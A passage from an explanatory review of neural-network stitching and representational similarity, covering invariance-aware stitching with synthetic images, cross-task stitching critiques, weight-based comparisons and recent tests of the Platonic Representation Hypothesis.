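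Synthetic images largely solved the problem for direct matching and functional latent alignment. With soft labels, the stitch still used the markers, though far less than before, and hard labels did no better than in ordinary stitching. The likely reason is again the target. The receiver classifies a real marked photograph of a cat as "cat" because of the cat, but the marker also predicts that output, so using the marker lowers the stitch's training loss. In a synthetic image, the marker may survive when the cat does not. The receiver never learned the marker, so its output for such an image is unrelated to the marker, and using the marker does not lower the loss.

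The first version includes an easier check that needs no synthetic images. The researchers trained the stitch on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. A stitch that has aligned shared features should also work on the classes left out of training, but one that has only moved a few clusters to the right places has nothing in its training to indicate where the missing classes belong. An arbitrary pairing of fish with birdsong therefore could not pass.

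All objectives lost accuracy when the stitch was trained on few classes. With an ImageNet sender, stitches trained with hard or soft labels lost more than the others, and functional latent alignment kept the most accuracy. Between two CIFAR-10 networks, functional latent alignment clearly outperformed the other objectives only when the stitch was trained on a single class. Hard labels consistently performed worst.

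### Robust and non-robust networks

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Ordinary classifiers misclassify almost all such images. In the first version of the study, a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 classified about 94% of normal test images correctly but none of the adversarial ones, although no colour value had changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in the training data, produced a robust network that classified about 85% of normal images and 41% of adversarial ones correctly.

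Robust and ordinary networks respond very differently to small changes, so one would expect their representations to differ too. Task loss matching could hide this difference completely. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used it to train the stitch on adversarial examples, two ordinary networks joined together could score well on adversarial images even though neither was robust, because the stitch supplied the robustness. With direct matching or functional latent alignment, the stitched model was robust only if at least one of the two networks was.

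The revised study tested whether the two kinds of network share invariances and found them less alike than ordinary stitching suggests, whichever objective is used. In the new test, agreement was highest between two robust networks. Ordinary stitching did not show this in any of the comparisons. The results for VGG-16, the transformers and the larger ImageNet images led to similar conclusions.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* similarly found that two ordinary ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts share far fewer invariances than their CKA suggests. It argues that adversarially trained networks should share more, because their training explicitly teaches them to ignore the same small changes.

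Two ordinary networks with the same task, data and design may also score well below a perfect match on the new test, so a low score alone can't show that two networks learned unrelated things. The useful comparison is between a pair's score and the score of two networks that differ only in their random initialization.

### How much depends on the synthetic images

A synthetic image built from noise may be unlike anything in the receiver's training data, and an odd response may reflect that unfamiliarity rather than a difference in cues. This could also explain part of the result for robust networks. If synthetic images made with a robust sender look more like real photographs, agreement will be higher even if the two networks' cues match no better.

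Athanasiadis and colleagues checked for a related problem by comparing a network with itself. They gave the early layers a real image and the other copy of the network its synthetic partner, then swapped the two images. Since the copies are identical, any disagreement must come from the images. With direct matching, agreement was close to perfect everywhere, so the search had matched the activations at the join.

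With hard labels, agreement was also fairly high on CIFAR-10, but on the larger ImageNet images it dropped noticeably from the early or middle layers onwards. They argue that this drift can't explain the main results, in which agreement fell steadily with depth. That is a fair point about the shape of the curves, but the drift could still account for some of the fall on ImageNet. The check also shows only that the images work for the sender, not that they are reasonable inputs for a different receiver.

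A deeper difficulty is that the score depends on which images the search finds, since many images can share one set of activations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* tested the extreme case by searching for images that one network represents identically and the other represents as differently as possible. Shared invariance fell to nearly zero, even for two adversarially trained networks. The researchers considered this too pessimistic to be useful and kept to arbitrary images. But those images are whichever ones a particular search reaches from random noise, and a search that started from other photographs might give different scores.

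Making the images also takes a lot of computation. Each sender needs a new set at every join, because each layer discards different information. At 200 steps per image, one ResNet-18 with nine joins and 50,000 training images requires 90 million image updates before any stitch is trained. Athanasiadis and colleagues left out the usual random cropping and flipping, because a flipped synthetic image may no longer match its original and making new ones would be impractical.

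The new test has another limitation, which better images would not fix. If the sender's early layers keep everything in the image, the only input with the same activations as $x$ is $x$ itself. Then $x'$ is a copy of the original, and the new test reduces to ordinary stitching with targets from the receiver. A sender that has learned nothing but preserves all the detail could pass at an early join. The new test therefore can't show whether the early layers of a scene network and an object network compute the same features or have just not discarded much yet. It becomes informative once the sender has started to discard information.

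### Choosing an objective without a known answer

No objective was best in every setting. With synthetic images, functional latent alignment gave the most agreement in convolutional networks, and soft labels gave the most in transformers. On ViT-Tiny, the smaller transformer, direct matching was much less affected by the added markers than functional latent alignment was. Soft labels gave erratic results when the receiver was an ordinary convolutional network and the stitch was trained only on adversarial examples.

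Soft labels also failed a basic check on ViT-Base, the larger transformer. When the researchers stitched the network to itself on ImageNet images, training did not find the best stitch, which is the one that changes nothing. The same problem occurred to a lesser degree with a ResNet-18. A low soft-label score for two different ViT-Base networks is therefore weak evidence that they are dissimilar.

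Any trained stitch sets only a lower limit on what the best one could do, which is a reason to pick the objective that gives the highest agreement. That objective changes with the architecture, so a researcher comparing two new networks would have to try several objectives and stitch each network to itself first. The published scores also come from three runs that used different senders with the same receiver, so they show little about how much the choice of receiver matters.

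The more basic problem is that nobody knows how similar two trained networks really are. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that they could not reach definitive conclusions without this ground truth. They instead rely on comparisons where the right order seems intuitively clear. For example, a network should be more similar to a copy of itself than to a network that reads pixel markers, and the new test ranks them that way while ordinary stitching does not. Intuition is less helpful for judging an ImageNet sender and a CIFAR-10 receiver.

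*ReSi* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, addresses this by building groups of models whose similarity is known from their design, then ranking 24 existing measures by how well they recover it. The same test could be applied to invariance-aware stitching and to a version of CKA that Athanasiadis and colleagues computed on synthetic images. This version of CKA also revealed differences that ordinary CKA had missed, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the images and would help other measures. But the two scores sometimes differed considerably, and only a test on pairs of networks whose similarity is known could show which is more accurate.

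All the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. The birdsong network would be an informative next case. One could use spectrograms as the stitching data, search for images that an ImageNet sender represents the same way as a given recording, and check whether the birdsong network still classifies them as the same bird.

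## Do these results weaken the case that networks converge on shared representations?

The results weaken stitching as evidence for convergence, but they give little reason to think that networks don't converge. A working stitch can't establish that two networks use the same information, because networks trained to use different information can also be stitched successfully. However, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known version of the convergence claim, rests mainly on comparisons of which inputs different networks place close together, and those comparisons have their own problems.

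### Three claims a stitch might support

"Similar representations" can mean several things, and cross-task success bears on each of them differently.

Convergence can mean that two networks divide inputs into compatible classes, so that the receiver can give different answers for any two groups the sender separates. Cross-task success is consistent with this claim but also shows how weak the claim is. When ImageNet layers were stitched to a birdsong classifier, the experimenters chose which of the classifier's answers to match with each animal.

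The claim that networks converge on shared representations can also mean that they use the same cues. Successful stitching doesn't show this, because the colour and digit networks can be stitched together even though they use different cues.

Convergence can also mean that networks compute the same features on the way to their answers. Networks could share features without relying on the same cues. For example, two networks could both detect edges in their early layers, but one could then rely on texture and the other on outline. When networks are stitched at a late layer, success across tasks hardly bears on whether they share features, because the receiving network contributes little more than a linear classifier. At a middle layer, such success weakens the inference from a working stitch to shared features, since an ImageNet network sorted a thousand clusters of random noise that no network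 had computed.

The claim that networks converge on shared representations requires that they share features, or something close to them. It would not be a discovery if they shared only their classifications, because any two accurate classifiers for the same task agree about classes.

### How much weight a success loses

A test that sometimes passes the wrong pairs can still be informative. How informative depends on how often it does so. Suppose someone wants to know whether two networks use the same cues. By Bayes' rule,

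$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{different})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the following example are invented. Before stitching, the two possibilities are equally likely, and 90% of pairs with the same cues pass.

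| Pairs with different cues that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of same cues after a pass | Chance of same cues after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

After a pass, someone who believed the first row and then learned that the second was correct should lower their confidence from 90% to 60%, even though similar networks behave the same way in both rows. Passing at many joins doesn't fully restore the lost confidence, because the joins are all between the same two networks and so aren't independent tests.

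Smith and colleagues argue that if even one mismatched pair passes, stitching can't identify shared information. They are right if "identify" means "prove". But their counterexamples don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would still be useful evidence.

In the researchers' own ResNet-50 experiments, either 28% or 89% of the 18 joins pass, depending only on the baseline. Neither figure estimates the general rate, because the researchers chose the three pairs of networks to make a point, and in two of the pairs both networks learned the same labels. Estimating the general rate would require many pairs with known cues, chosen without regard to whether they were likely to stitch.

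### The case against functional evidence, and the replies

Smith and colleagues count two representations as similar only if they capture the same information. By that standard, a network that identifies birds by song differs from one that identifies them by sight, and two visual networks differ if one uses a bird's shape and the other its plumage. They reject the idea that a shared understanding of reality explains their results, since it is hard to imagine what understanding networks could share across photographs, birdsong and random noise.

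The researchers who reported these results don't claim to have refuted convergence. Converged networks might well stitch together, but networks can also stitch together without having converged, so these researchers want the case for convergence to rest on more than functional alignment. Athanasiadis and colleagues accept that mismatched networks can look similar, and say this happens because ordinary stitching ignores what each network is invariant to.

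One reply is that the experiments with colour patches, noise and birdsong don't refute the results that Bansal and colleagues got for networks trained on the same task. Smith and colleagues say themselves that they deliberately departed from the original procedure by training the stitch on a task that the receiver had never learned.

The reply is valid for the cases it covers, but these don't include the matched coloured digits, where both networks could already do the task and the procedure was standard. The changed data also matter to the general argument, which assumes that a stitch is too weak to create compatibility. With random noise as the input, any compatibility must have come from the stitch and the receiver.

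Another reply is that clustering explains success much better when networks are joined at late layers than at early ones, so shared features may still explain success at the early ones. This reply is an inference from the experiments, not a published objection.

A third reply, which Huh and colleagues published before the objection appeared, is that their argument covers only systems that must do well at many tasks. They allow that a specialised system may use shortcuts, or even representations detached from reality. A network that names ten background colours is extremely specialised, so their argument doesn't cover it.

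But this exemption also weakens some of the evidence for the hypothesis. Lenc and Vedaldi's classifiers were each trained on one task, as were the supervised CIFAR-10 networks that Bansal and colleagues stitched, so anyone who dismisses the colour network as too narrow should give those studies less weight too. Stitches between large pretrained models are more relevant, and some of them are hard to explain by moving clusters around.

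Both sides also start from the observation that deep networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suggest this tendency strengthens with size and pushes large networks towards the same solution. Smith and colleagues point out that the simple solution is often a shortcut. Both could be right, because networks trained on the same biased data might all adopt the same shortcut. They would then have converged, but not on a model of reality. Experiments on small networks trained on one task can't test whether training on many tasks would prevent this.

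### Similar information "in some sense"

Hernandez and colleagues viewed stitching more favourably in 2022, despite doubts about what stitches do. They reasoned that if two representations can serve similar purposes, "then in some sense they encode similar information". They wanted to know whether representations share information partly because the answer might support soft guarantees that a network is safe, fair or robust.

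One explanation they offer for why late layers can replace much earlier ones is that networks discard detail until only the class remains, so a stitch only has to pass on the class. If so, the representations are similar in that they encode the class label.

On matched images, the colour network and the digit network share that information. But this shared information can't support the guarantees that Hernandez and colleagues had in mind, because the digit network keeps working when the backgrounds change and the colour network doesn't. Their principle doesn't apply to the photograph and birdsong networks, because those weren't trained for a common purpose.

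Almudévar and Ortega make the phrase precise by tying similarity to a task and to a family of permitted stitches. Two representations can be similar for one task and different for another. They prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser task derived from it. If $Y' = g(Y)$, so that the coarse label follows from the detailed one, then

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Z_2; Y' \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

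If $Z_2$ adds no information about the detailed label beyond what $Z_1$ contains, it also adds none about any label computed from the detailed one. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, so two representations that are similar for reconstruction are similar for every task that depends only on the input.

They tested the rule on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They used the same networks for both tasks, and pairs of layers scored at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to training noise.

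Success on ten classes doesn't guarantee success on a finer task. In the coloured-digit example, a representation that kept only colour would score perfectly when each digit always appears on its own background colour. It would fail if digits and backgrounds were combined at random and the task was to name both, which has 100 possible answers.

### Does a two-way requirement exclude the cross-task pairs?

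Almudévar and Ortega also require stitching to work well in both directions. It did for the matched coloured digits. For networks trained on unrelated tasks, the answer depends on the task used for comparison.

On the photographs of fish and birds, ImageNet layers stitched into the birdsong network easily beat that network's own 6.6%. To meet the requirement in the other direction, layers trained on birdsong would have to give the ImageNet network's late layers enough information to recognise sharks and hens about as well as usual. Smith and colleagues report no such experiment, but a network trained only on spectrograms would probably fail, which would exclude the pair.

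Colour patches lead to the opposite answer, because a network trained on digits and one trained on colours would count as functionally similar for naming colours. The colour network stitched into the greyscale digit network reached 100% on the patches. The evidence for the reverse direction is indirect. The digit network stitched to itself also reached 100%, even at the last join, where a stitched model is a linear classifier on the sender's activations. The digit network's final activations must therefore separate the colours linearly, and an affine stitch could pass this colour information to the colour network's classifier without loss, provided that the classifier's weights have full rank.

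The same pair would probably fail if the task were greyscale digits. The colour network stitched to itself did worse on digits than an untrained sender did, so its activations seem to preserve information about digits poorly.

The networks trained on ordinary and stylised photographs fall in between. On ordinary photographs, the ImageNet sender raised the stylised receiver's accuracy from 60.2% to 74.3%, a ratio of 1.24. A reverse stitch at the last join must be able to reach at least 60.2%, because the stylised network's own classifier does. The ImageNet network's own accuracy is 76.1%, so the reverse ratio would be at least 0.79. The reverse stitch would need 72.3% to pass Almudévar and Ortega's threshold for high similarity, a ratio of 0.95.

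In each of these cross-task cases, stitching easily improves on the network that never learned the task. The conclusion therefore depends on stitching into the network that did learn it, as Lenc and Vedaldi designed their test to do. Requiring stitching to work in both directions rules out arbitrary pairings, such as sharks with bird species, but it doesn't help when the task is so easy that almost any layers preserve the classes.

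### Comparing weights instead of activations

There is other evidence that networks trained on different datasets compute similar features. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of VGG-type networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

In a convolutional layer, each pair of input and output channels has a small grid of weights called a spatial filter. Guth and Ménard computed the main patterns of variation among the filters in each layer. From the second layer on, these patterns were nearly the same at every depth and for all three datasets. They also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels.

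They then fixed the filters to these common patterns and trained only the weights that mix channels, which recovered most of the usual performance. Channel weights are harder to compare because each network arranges its channels differently. The researchers therefore found the rotation $A$ that best maps one network's activations $\phi$ onto the other's,

$$\min_{A^{\top}A = I} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert A\phi(x) - \phi'(x) \big\rVert^2,$$

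and applied it to the weights of the next layer. They summarised each layer's weights by a covariance matrix $C$, which records the directions in which the weights vary most, and compared two layers by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert C_1^{1/2} C_2^{1/2} \rVert_1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C_1 \, \mathrm{tr}\,C_2}},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the singular values. They rescaled the result so that 0 corresponds to randomly rotated weights and 1 to a fresh sample of neurons with the same covariance. The channel weights were similar across datasets well beyond the first few layers, though less so than the spatial filters.

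A match under rotation is better evidence for shared features than a working stitch, because the map wasn't fitted using labels. A rotation also can't amplify a faint signal or discard an unhelpful one, as an affine stitch can. But the comparison is still between whole populations of neurons, so it doesn't show that the two networks contain the same individual detectors.

The result with random labels suggests that the spatial patterns come mostly from the images and the architecture rather than the task. That would explain why early layers are interchangeable between networks trained on scenes and on objects. It also means that the similarity is weak evidence of how the networks use what they detect. All three datasets consist of natural photographs, so a network trained on spectrograms would be a good one to test next.

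### What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rests on

Huh and colleagues use stitching as background evidence in their survey of earlier work. They cite Lenc and Vedaldi for the claim that networks trained on different image datasets learn similar representations, and Bansal and colleagues for the match between networks trained with and without labels. For convergence between images and text, they cite Merullo and colleagues, who used a linear map to stitch image networks into a language model.

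Some of this support is weaker than the survey suggests. The survey reports that the scene and object networks could be aligned with good performance, but this was no longer true at the fifth convolutional layer. It does add that early layers are more interchangeable than late ones.

It also cites Moschella and colleagues, who exchanged encoders and decoders without training a stitching layer, even between English and French. The objection that a trained stitch creates the compatibility doesn't apply to that work.

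For their own measurements, Huh and colleagues define a representation's structure by its kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs. They compare two kernels by how many nearest neighbours the kernels share, a calculation that uses neither stitching nor class labels. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give one the images and the other the matching captions.

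Their theoretical argument doesn't use stitching either. They imagine a world of discrete events, each of which produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. A certain kind of network learns which observations tend to occur together. At its optimum, the similarity between two observations is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where the logarithm measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict and $c$ is a constant. Since images and captions correspond one to one with events, both have the same probabilities, so both networks arrive at the same kernel up to a constant. The proof needs that one-to-one correspondence, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge real images and captions don't have.

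The convergence they describe is stronger than anything a stitch could show. If two networks agreed on every distance between inputs, one representation would be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other, and an affine map of the whole activation vector could reproduce the receiver's activations exactly. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives a looser version of this link in its bound on stitching error. But a successful affine stitch doesn't imply that the networks agree on distances, because an affine map can stretch some directions and flatten others, which changes which inputs are neighbours.

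Even if every stitching experiment had succeeded, most of the hypothesis that networks converge on shared representations would remain unproved. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* fairly calls stitching a "rigorous test" of functional interchangeability, but that is a narrower property than convergence.

### Recent tests of the hypothesis

Researchers disagree about how strong the remaining evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls it "already overwhelming", but several studies from 2026 find much weaker evidence, at least between images and text.

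To correct for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the similarity many times and used a high value from the shuffled scores, $\tau$, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The models still differed in how far apart they placed neighbouring inputs. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

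Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned how the neighbours were found. Huh and colleagues had searched for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In so small a collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

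The overlap between images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

A simple calculation shows how far broad categories alone can go. Suppose that two models sort $n$ items into the same $C$ equal categories and agree on nothing else, so that each picks its $k$ neighbours at random within the category. The expected overlap is about

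$$\frac{k}{n/C} = \frac{kC}{n}.$$

If two networks group items into the same ten categories but order them randomly within each category, their sets of ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items should overlap by about 0.10, not far below the measured 0.135. With ten neighbours among 15 million items, the expected overlap is practically zero, but it stays at 0.10 if the number of neighbours, $k$, is always 1% of the number of items, $n$. The measured overlaps follow the same pattern.

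The model is too crude to explain everything. For it to produce an overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items, the networks would have to share about 12,000 categories. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

The same calculation applies to the coloured digits. If one network clustered matched images by colour and another clustered them by shape, both would group the same images together. Their neighbours would overlap about ten times as often as chance predicts, even though the networks used different cues. Neighbour overlap therefore has a weakness similar to the one Smith and colleagues found in stitching, although arbitrary pairings of classes can't produce high overlap.

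Koepke and colleagues also tested whether stronger language models still align better with vision. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, recent models did not follow the earlier trend. Extrapolating that trend predicted their alignment less accurately than using their average for every model. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they apply tests of different strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The original hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, which is the strongest test the paper considers, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weaker tests.

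Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both critiques. The correction for chance can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a maximum over many layers depends on how many directions a model's activations vary in. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from upward (0.68) to downward (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from the features of individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction. They consider convergence on global structure an open question.

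They also attribute at least part of the collapse in larger collections to scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues would have little reason to object, because they argue that full convergence would have to hold at fine scales as well. The high overlap between models of the same kind suggests that models can pass a fine-scale test.

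*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models may agree on how inputs are connected across a whole collection without agreeing on how far apart they are. Part of the evidence is the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little information beyond neighbour overlap.

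An untrained control matters here as much as it does for stitching. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared architecture. The comparison doesn't settle whether trained models become more alike as they improve, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

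*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the hypothesis lacks a good criterion for what a representation is about. Without one, researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. On matched images, for example, the same activation could stand for the digit 7 or for the colour behind it. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to examine how a system uses its representations in tasks. Stitching does examine use, but on matched images it still doesn't show whether the activation stands for the digit or the colour.
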